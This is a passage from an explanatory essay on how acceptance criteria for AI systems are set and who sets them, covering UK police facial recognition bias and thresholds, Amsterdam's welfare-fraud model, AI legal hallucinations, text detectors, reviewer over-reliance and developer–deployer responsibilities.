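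Machine learning causes a similar problem in aircraft. Aviation engineers normally trace each line of critical software back to a written requirement, but a neural network trained to recognise runways from pictures has no such lines. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for making such systems trustworthy enough to certify. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

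EASA's approach, developed in earlier guidance, replaces line-by-line tracing with checks on the learning process. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and test the model on data it has not seen. They also have to consider whether the crew can understand the output and notice when it is wrong. The checks get stricter as the model's authority and the harm an error could do increase.

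Suppose a neural network that detects runways is badly wrong once in 10,000 landings. The aircraft can still meet a one-in-a-billion target if the pilots and other instruments catch almost all of those errors, and if they don't tend to fail in the same conditions as the detector, such as fog. A driverless taxi has no pilot to catch its mistakes, and EASA has left the aviation systems most like it for later.

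## Who decides when one group gains from a system and another bears its errors?

A passenger in a driverless taxi benefits from the ride and shares the risk of a crash. When police use software to identify a suspect from a photograph, investigators, victims of crime and the wider public benefit, but a false match can lead officers to an innocent person's home. Net benefit can't settle whether that is fair, because it adds up the gains and harms regardless of who receives them. So it matters who sets the criterion, and who can loosen it later.

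### Searching 19 million custody photos

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photos. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The software scores how similar each photo is to the picture and returns those that score above an operating threshold.

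The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photos. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that still returned somebody.

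At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches for people who were in the database. The false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match, was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photo comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture.

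These figures change a great deal with the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False results per 1,000: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

Press accounts such as Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* give the rates of 5.5%, 4.0% and 0.04% without the threshold, which was 0.8. The laboratory analysed that threshold because the differences between groups were visible there, and its report doesn't give the threshold that police use. The Home Office's summary refers only to "the operational setting", at which the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. On the laboratory's figures, that is consistent with a threshold of 0.8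 or lower. If police used 0.75, the rate for Black people would be 23.7% instead of 5.5%.

The national database that police search also has about a hundred times as many photos as the test database, so the software has more strangers to confuse with a suspect. The volunteers' pictures in the test were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas police often work from poor security footage, which makes true matches harder to find.

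The rate for white people is also very imprecise. Its standard error is as large as the rate, which suggests that all the false results in that group came from pictures of a single person. The estimate that the rate for Black people is 137 times as high is therefore unreliable as an exact figure, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### One month at a stricter threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that the council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer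 leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

A "potential match" can be the right person or a stranger, so that fall may be less harmful to investigators than it sounds. The figures fit two very different situations, which the rows below illustrate with invented numbers. For simplicity, both rows assume that each successful search returns either a true match or a false one.

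| In 1,000 searches | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures, 150 of the people are in the database | 150 true, 410 false | 140 true, 0 false | 10 true, 410 false |
| Poor pictures, 500 of the people are in the database | 500 true, 60 false | 140 true, 0 false | 360 true, 60 false |

In the first row, the higher threshold loses 7% of the true matches, about what the laboratory measured between 0.8 and 0.9. Nearly all the lost leads were worthless, so investigators are better off without them. In the second row, many true matches score low because the pictures are poor, so the police lose most of the suspects they would have found. The fall from 56% to 14% means officers had fewer names to follow up, but it doesn't measure how many of those names were correct.

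The police could have found out by taking a few hundred solved cases, in which they already knew who was in the picture, and running each search at both thresholds. They could also have tried a threshold in between. At 0.85, the system found 97.4% of true matches in the laboratory's pictures, and the remaining differences in false positives were not statistically significant.

Newer software was another option. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version police use dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since.

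The forces' complaint deserves some weight, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free to harm more people. But the people who wanted the leads made the decision. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not hear about it until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for "urgent clarity".

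### Do trained reviewers solve the problem?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything. A trained operator compares the faces first, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Officers are supposed to treat a result as intelligence, a lead to check, and never as proof. The argument is serious because a false result that an operator rejects in ten seconds does almost no harm.

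However, the laboratory didn't test the reviewers, so its results don't show how many false matches they catch. Review would also leave the inequality in place unless reviewers did better with the groups for whom the software does worse. If they rejected 95% of false matches for everyone, false matches would still get through in about 3 per 1,000 searches for Black people and 0.02 per 1,000 for white people. The reviewers' task is also harder than telling two random faces apart, because the strangers they have to reject are the ones the software found most similar out of millions.

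The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings on these searches, officially called retrospective facial recognition (RFR), in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some checked too little before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

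These findings weaken the defence, but they don't show how often it fails. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", Quinn reports.

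The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted. The people in those photos bear a risk of false matches that they shouldn't face at any threshold.

The ICO has since audited five forces that use facial recognition. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on every force to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from whom the police put on their lists.

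### A replacement that made no errors in the test

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same set of pictures. The algorithm scores matches on a different scale, and at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 it found every true match and returned no false ones. If that held in police work, nobody would have to give up leads to make the system fairer.

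The result may not hold, in part because the test included only 60 Black women. Even with no errors in that group, the algorithm could plausibly produce false matches for up to 5% of Black women. Blurred pictures would also lower the scores of true matches, and investigators might then ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024. When the laboratory lowered the threshold far enough to give a false result in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. With only 401 volunteers, that difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test the algorithm again at whatever threshold the police choose.

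### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced a similar conflict and handled it more openly. The city investigates some welfare applicants before it pays them, and caseworkers choose which ones. Officials wanted a model called Smart Check to choose instead, by scoring how likely each application was to contain errors or fraud. The city would save staff time and money, but applicants wrongly flagged would be investigated when they were already short of money. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed history of the project in 2025.

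Before the pilot, the city required Smart Check to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, find more of the applications with real problems, and not wrongly flag some groups much more often than others. The developers left out nationality and gender, but an early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often. To correct this, they gave some training examples more weight, and the gap nearly disappeared in testing.

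The strongest objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare. Its members thought the project treated applicants as suspects. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city consulted, also thought the problems were too fundamental to fix with a better model. The city went ahead, since it did not need their consent.

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023, on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, without being better at finding problems. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for welfare, ended the project after the city had spent about half a million euros on it.

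Setting conditions in advance made it much harder for Amsterdam to explain away a bad result. The British police also had a measurement and a safeguard, but no published limit that the software had to meet, so the forces' complaints were enough to undo the safeguard. Amsterdam's conditions tested only whether the model worked, not whether the city should score applicants at all. The Participation Council would still have objected if the pilot had gone well. Ending the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, who can also be biased.

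### A project with no written definition of success

A public body can also avoid the argument by never writing down what would count as success. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows a project on Brazil's national participation platform over 15 months. Citizens had submitted more than 60,000 policy proposals, and the team was building a model to sort them by theme so that officials could read and answer them. Officials would save time, but a citizen whose proposal was sorted under the wrong theme might not get a proper answer.

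The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 documents. They counted a requirement or criterion as formalised if someone had stated it in a project issue or a meeting note.

| | Number | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria (when to accept an output) | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria (how to assess the system) | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria (what would make the project worthwhile) | 17 | 0 |

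Many of the written criteria were checks that the software ran properly. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted the team had never defined one. The themes came from a government vocabulary. The director of the body that requested the platform described this vocabulary as the administration's language, not the citizen's. None of the six interviewees reported testing the results with citizens, and Ferreira and colleagues found no substantive discussion of whether the model worked worse for some groups or ways of writing.

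This evidence comes from one project, and the first author worked on it. The documents came from the team building the system, so government files might contain criteria that the researchers didn't see. There is also no evidence that the classifier ever went into full use. Still, not one success criterion appeared even in a meeting note, so people outside the team had no threshold to object to.

### Asking people what trade they would accept

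One way to involve affected people is to ask them how many extra false results they would accept for each extra true match. A police force could show a panel what happens to searches with pictures of Black people when the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.80. On the laboratory's figures, the software finds 24 more true matches per 1,000 searches that have one, and returns 49 more false results per 1,000 searches that don't. If half of all searches have a true match, the force gets about 2 extra false results for each extra true match. If only 15% do, it gets about 12. The panel can then discuss whether 2 or 12 is acceptable.

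Whether 12 false results are acceptable depends on what follows them. If an operator rejects each one at a glance, 12 may seem fine. They would seem very different to Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime who says that police detained him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him. The force therefore has to measure how often false results lead to questioning or arrest before it can usefully ask whether 12 is acceptable.

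This method is fairly cheap, but as the bowel-cancer survey showed, answers can change with the presentation, and some people refuse to trade at all. Changing the denominator of an error rate is an easy way to influence the answers. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a trial that produced nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. Dividing by the number of faces scanned makes the error rate look tiny, at about one in 150,000, but someone stopped in the street would want to know what share of the alerts were wrong.

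Even a representative panel can give little weight to the people who bear the errors. About 4% of people in England and Wales are Black, so a panel of 100 would include about four Black members, and their answers would hardly affect the median. A force should recruit many more people from the groups with the highest error rates and report their answers separately. It should also include victims of crime, some of whom will belong to those groups.

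Consultation also takes time, which public bodies may not allow. *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* (Burt, 2026) reports that a privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates called the police's consultation on facial recognition rushed and inadequate.

### Minimum levels for each group

A second method sets a level that the system must reach for every group, however well it performs on average. This is better than requiring equal error rates. The police could meet that requirement by lowering the threshold for pictures of white people until they too had 55 false results per 1,000 searches, which would harm more white people and help nobody.

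Whoever defines the groups can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the rule for police searches is that, for each group, the software must find at least 95% of true matches and return at most 10 false results per 1,000 searches. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software passes if the groups are Black, Asian and white people. It fails if the rule also separates men and women, because the rate of false results for Black women is 12 per 1,000. The rate for Black men is zero, which brings the combined rate for Black people within the limit.

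Dividing people into finer groups protects them better but requires more volunteers for testing. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of a group's members get false matches requires testing about 300 of them and finding no errors. The laboratory had 401 volunteers, but six groups by ethnicity and sex would require 1,800, and dividing each into four age bands would require 7,200.

The smallest groups are the most likely to be missing from the results. The test included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but the laboratory reported no separate rates for them.

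Someone also has to choose which error rate to limit. Suppose a welfare model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In each group, it flags 80% of the applications with real problems and 10% of the others. In one group 20% of applications have problems, and in the other 5% do.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% have problems | 160 | 80 | 67% |
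| 5% have problems | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Both groups have the same false positive rate, but most flags in the second group are wrong. A city that wanted flags to be equally reliable in both groups would have to accept different false positive rates.

Even a system with equal error rates can burden one group more if the police search for its members more often. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, about 10% of people were Black, more than twice their share of the population. If searches followed the same pattern, Black people would face more than twice as many false matches as their share of the population would predict, even with equal error rates. The laboratory found that the mix of people in the pictures can affect who appears in the results more than bias in the algorithm does. A limit on errors per search doesn't address this imbalance, so a police force would also need to count how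 many people in each group it wrongly investigates each year.

### Giving affected people a veto

The strongest method gives each party a condition that the system must meet before anyone may use it. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study this mathematically in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. Each stakeholder has a private minimum standard and answers only "accept" or "reject" to each proposal. The task is to find an option that everybody accepts, or prove that none exists.

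Suppose the police insist on finding at least 98% of true matches, and a residents' group insists on at most 10 false results per 1,000 searches for any group. With the old software, a threshold of 0.85 is too high for the police, because it finds only 97.4% of true matches, and too low for the residents, because it gives 12 false results per 1,000 searches for Black women. Raising the threshold would miss more matches and lowering it would give more false results, so no threshold satisfies both. Choo and colleagues point out that such a result is useful because it shows that people should stop looking for a compromise and change the options. The new algorithm would satisfy both sides, at least on the laboratory's pictures.

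They also show that a random mix of options can sometimes pass when no single option does, for example by sending a fixed share of cases to a more cautious system. This wouldn't help the police much. Running a tenth of searches at a threshold of 0.80 and the rest at 0.90 would give about 5.5 false results per 1,000 for Black people and find 92.6% of true matches, while a single threshold of 0.85 gives 6 per 1,000 and finds 97.4%.

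Vetoes require a lot of consultation. Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so a city can't ask every resident and must rely on representatives. People without an organisation to represent them, such as those with old custody photos, may then have no veto. A single party can also block a system that would help many others, and those who would have benefited, such as future crime victims, rarely take part in the decision. Blocking a system also keeps current practice in place, which may be worse.

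A veto over the whole system is therefore hard to justify unless the system would violate somebody's rights, as the Participation Council believed Smart Check would. A narrower veto has fewer drawbacks. The operator could tighten a limit at any time, but loosening one would require the consent of an outside body that includes people from the groups most at risk. If the body refused, it would have to give reasons, and the operator could apply again with better evidence.

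British police currently have much more freedom than that. The inspectors found no comprehensive law governing facial recognition. With live cameras, forces can lower the threshold without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. In the same article, Scotland's biometrics commissioner describes the police in England and Wales as "marking their own homework".

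The government announced an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In 2024, a watchdog with the power to refuse a lower threshold could have kept the stricter one in place until the police showed how many of their lost leads were true matches. A watchdog that could only comment afterwards would not have changed what happened.

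## When is a less accurate system good enough?

A buyer can accept a less accurate system when its errors do little harm and are easy to notice and undo, and when users can check the output with less effort than doing the work themselves. For example, a wrong word in the automatic subtitles of a staff meeting usually does no harm because everybody notices it, whereas a false face match can send the police to an innocent person's home. The case for accepting lower accuracy is stronger if the alternative is no service at all. Most uses meet only some of these conditions, so the buyer needs a way to weigh them against each other.

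### A rule for output that somebody checks

Using a system is worthwhile if this sum is positive:

benefit − checking cost − error rate × share of errors missed × loss per missed error

The rule resembles net benefit, but it also includes the checker's time and mistakes. Suppose software drafts replies to customers. Each draft saves 5 minutes of writing and takes 1 minute to check, and the checker misses one error in five. If a missed error takes 50 minutes to sort out, the break-even error rate is 4 ÷ (0.2 × 50), or 40%. If it takes 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, the break-even rate is 0.2%. Software that gets a third of its drafts wrong would therefore be good enough in the first case, but software that gets only 0.3% wrong would not be good enough in the second.

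The office's third option is to send the drafts unread. Checking takes a minute, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss of more than a minute.

| Loss per missed error | Use without checking | Use and check | Don't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | error rate below 2.5% | 2.5% to 40% | above 40% |
| 10,000 minutes | below 0.0125% | 0.0125% to 0.2% | above 0.2% |

The rule is slightly too lenient because it leaves out the time spent fixing the errors the checker finds. If each fix takes 5 minutes, the 40% falls to about 29%. The rule can also be too strict, because people make mistakes too. If a person would otherwise do the work, only the errors the system makes beyond what that person would make should count.

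Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how much harm a missed error could do before a tool stops being worth using. In one of Lijo's examples, consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, and few wrong recommendations to a client do so little.

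### Translation: when neither side can check

A tourist who translates a menu with a phone can ask the waiter about a strange dish. A patient who gets translated instructions for a medicine usually can't read the English original, and the doctor can't read the translation. Almost any error will go unnoticed, and it may be serious.

An American health regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex, technical or non-literal. A notice about parking would normally need no review. The regulation applies to organisations such as hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding, and it was in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*.

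The regulation sets no maximum error rate for the software. That is sensible, because even a fairly low rate would be dangerous if nobody could notice the errors. But the time the check takes per patient varies a great deal. An hour spent reviewing a consent form that 5,000 patients will read comes to less than a second per patient. Spending 15 minutes on one patient's discharge notes is a substantial burden, and the patient may be waiting to go home.

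The same regulation accepts much lower quality when the alternative is no service. If somebody's safety is in imminent danger, staff may rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, to interpret until they find a qualified interpreter. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* notes that the rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI interpreting. It would be odd if a nurse in an emergency could use the patient's ten-year-old as an interpreter but not an app that may well interpret better.

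### Legal work: missing documents and invented cases

In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, which may be among hundreds of thousands of files. Lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from their decisions on some of the files and ranks the rest. They measure its performance by recall, the share of the relevant documents that it finds.

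Courts don't expect the search to find everything. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas accepted a recall of 85%. The judge cited guidance that 75% to 85% is appropriate in many cases, and knew of no court that had required 100%. Courts apply a proportionality test, weighing the likely value of more documents against the burden of producing them.

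The case shows that proportionality depends on what the documents would add as well as on the price of each one. Spirit, an aircraft parts maker, had spent about $600,000 to produce 9,128 relevant documents, or $66 each. Lawson, its former chief executive, wanted about 800 more that reviewers had already marked as relevant. Producing them would have cost about $40,000, or $50 each. The judge refused the request because the documents seemed unlikely to add much, and noted that Lawson had declined to pay for them. In a dispute over some $50 million, one decisive document would have justified the expense, but the judge didn't think the case depended on a "smoking gun".

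Courts are starting to treat generative AI in the same way. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, a federal court in California rejected every objection to LinkedIn's plan to review documents with generative AI (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, *Old Rules, New Tools*, 2026). New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that the court also refused to make LinkedIn disclose the tool's error rate, partly because the plaintiffs had not pointed to a specific deficiency. But it is hard to find a deficiency without knowing the error rate, so the side harmed by missed documents must largely trust that the tool works well. A more specific challenge can succeed. Two days later, a court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the documents in its training set that counted as irrelevant, according to DISCO,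 which sells legal software.

Courts are much less forgiving of invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

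The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better AI models for the decline. But the latest figures will probably rise, because many cases seem to be added late. These counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so more than 200 of them seem to have been added after that.

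The checking-cost rule helps explain why courts tolerate a search that misses 15% of the relevant documents but may punish a lawyer for citing one invented case. Finding the missing documents is expensive, and many of them repeat what the other side already has. Looking up a citation is free and takes about a minute, while an invented citation wastes the judge's time and can damage the client's case.

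Legal research software doesn't have to be nearly perfect, as long as the lawyer looks up every case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17% to 33%. A lawyer could still save time with such a tool if looking up the cases takes less time than the tool saves.

Other errors are much harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer who chaired their firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in a filing didn't exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real, and had to pay $2,500.

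Omissions are even harder to detect. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a document doesn't show what is missing from it, so the only way to find a missed precedent is to redo the research. Suppose a lookup misses 1% of invented cases, while a careful reader misses 90% of omissions. With the earlier figures and a loss of 50, any rate of invented cases would be acceptable, but the limit for omissions would be about 9%. A criterion for AI-drafted briefs should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error.

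### Detectors of AI-written text

A teacher can't look up who wrote an essay the way a lawyer can look up a citation. Detectors of AI-written text score an essay based on its wording and usually provide no evidence that the teacher or the student could check.

Early detectors were also very inaccurate for some students. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that people wrote for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

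The best detectors have improved a great deal since those results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first set a cap on the false positive rate and then see which detectors can stay below it. One commercial product, Pangram, met a cap of 0.5% and still caught most AI-written text.

Even a rate of 0.5% may be too high if flagged students face discipline. Repeating a failed course could easily take a student 10,000 minutes of work. If the other figures are as before, and hearings fail to clear one in five wrongly flagged students, the break-even rate is 0.2% of honest essays. At 0.5%, hearings would have to clear at least 92% of wrongly flagged students. That would be hard when the only evidence is a score, although earlier drafts and a document's edit history can help students who have kept them.

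The risk also grows with each essay. At that rate, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing may be flagged repeatedly. A disciplinary panel could then mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

If a flag leads only to a conversation about how the student wrote the essay, a false flag might take up 50 minutes, and a detector with a much higher error rate would be good enough. A university could reasonably allow that use and still refuse to accept the detector's score as proof of cheating.

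### Do people check less as systems improve?

All these calculations depend on the share of errors that people miss, and one in five may be too low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If checkers miss 70% of errors, the break-even rate in the first example falls from 40% to about 11%.

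Help from an AI may also do little for people when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but made no significant difference on those it had got wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked answers faster with an AI-written explanation but missed more of the errors.

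Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people check an AI's work less when the AI is more accurate. In his experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, either with no AI or with one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that recruiters with the less accurate AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, is sceptical because the recruiters also read different descriptions of the AI and the results were only just statistically significant. Collins doubts that a new experiment would find the same differences in the recruiters' accuracy, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to reappear.

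Checking less can be sensible. In Lijo's model, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to put right if the checker misses it. The checker should stop reading once the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to about 0.85%. That takes about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error and about 6 minutes if 3% do. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking isn't worthwhile. However, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low would take about 350 checked drafts in a row with no errors.

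The danger comes when the checker is wrong about the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the reviewer was told correctly that 30% of drafts contained an error, it let no errors through. When it was told 3% instead, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. This isn't direct evidence about people, but *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from human studies and found something similar. In a chess experiment, people's performance dropped sharply when the AI's advice got worse partway through, and only partly recovered. Misleading advice also made people do worse in tasks on art and dermatology.

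Over-reliance can cancel out a small improvement in the AI, but not a large one. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the share of errors that people miss rises from 20% to 50%. Missed errors then rise from 2% to 2.5% of cases. If the error rate falls to 1% instead, fewer errors get through than before even if people stop checking. The worst situation is a system that was excellent until an update or a new type of task made it less accurate, because its users have stopped checking by then.

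An organisation should therefore measure the share of errors its checkers miss, and keep measuring it as the system changes. It can plant a few known errors among the real cases and count how many the checkers catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test is likely to overstate how well the checkers catch real errors.

The way a system presents its output matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts did better when they saw the evidence the AI had found without its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing court cases were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an assistant that gave citations for them to check.

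### Small harms at scale

Errors that hardly matter one at a time can add up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. If each wasted ten minutes of one reader's time, the total would be about 24,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

Wide use alone doesn't make a worthwhile use harmful, because the benefits multiply as well. But the benefits and losses often fall on different people. A scientist who lets AI write the reference list saves time, while readers waste theirs looking for papers that don't exist. If the scientist ignores the readers' lost time, the tool looks worthwhile at almost any error rate, and checking looks like a waste of time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions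 research on service workers, whose main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

The loss in the rule therefore has to include losses to everyone affected, and someone other than the user may have to require the check. Journals and preprint servers are well placed to require it for references. Software can look up every reference when an author submits a paper, with a tiny fraction of the effort that readers would later waste on invented ones. A person would still have to check the references the software can't find, since some of those will be real.

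## What can be required of general-purpose models and agents whose uses are not known in advance?

A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can draft replies to customers at one company and edit software at a bank. Its developer can't write an acceptance criterion for every job, because it doesn't know how much harm an error would do in each one or whether anyone would check the output. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, knows these things, but it can't inspect the training data and has no practical way to find out how much the model would help somebody build a weapon.

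### Dividing the work

It makes sense to give each requirement to whoever can test it and act on the result.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon | sets the limit, tests the model and builds safeguards | reports misuse it notices |
| Quality of work on a particular task | publishes general results | sets the required level and tests its own cases |
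| Cheating and other unwanted behaviour | measures it and reduces it | limits what the system can reach |
| Updates | announces changes and keeps old versions available | tests again before switching |

The developer has to be responsible for preventing severe misuse, because a person who wants to build a weapon won't run an acceptance test, and the victims will have no dealings with either the developer or the company deploying the model.

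The EU's AI Act divides responsibility similarly. Developers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants, becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system and must ensure that it reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Dividing testing between the developer and the deployer fails when there is no deployer. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no hospital to test it for them, and terms of use that warn against relying on it for medical advice won't stop people from asking. When a use is this common and easy to foresee, the developer should do the deployer's testing too, with real members of the public.

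### What a deployer learns by testing its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It took tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and listed what it would expect of an employee on each. A model's score is the share of those requirements that its output meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

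*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On tasks from Epoch's own work, however, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

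A buyer who looked only at the index would have thought the two models interchangeable. Their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had also been close on the index a few weeks earlier, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but those two also tied on Epoch's work, at 65% each. A buyer can therefore infer little from similar index scores about how two models will compare on a particular employer's tasks. One reason is that an overall score averages over fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

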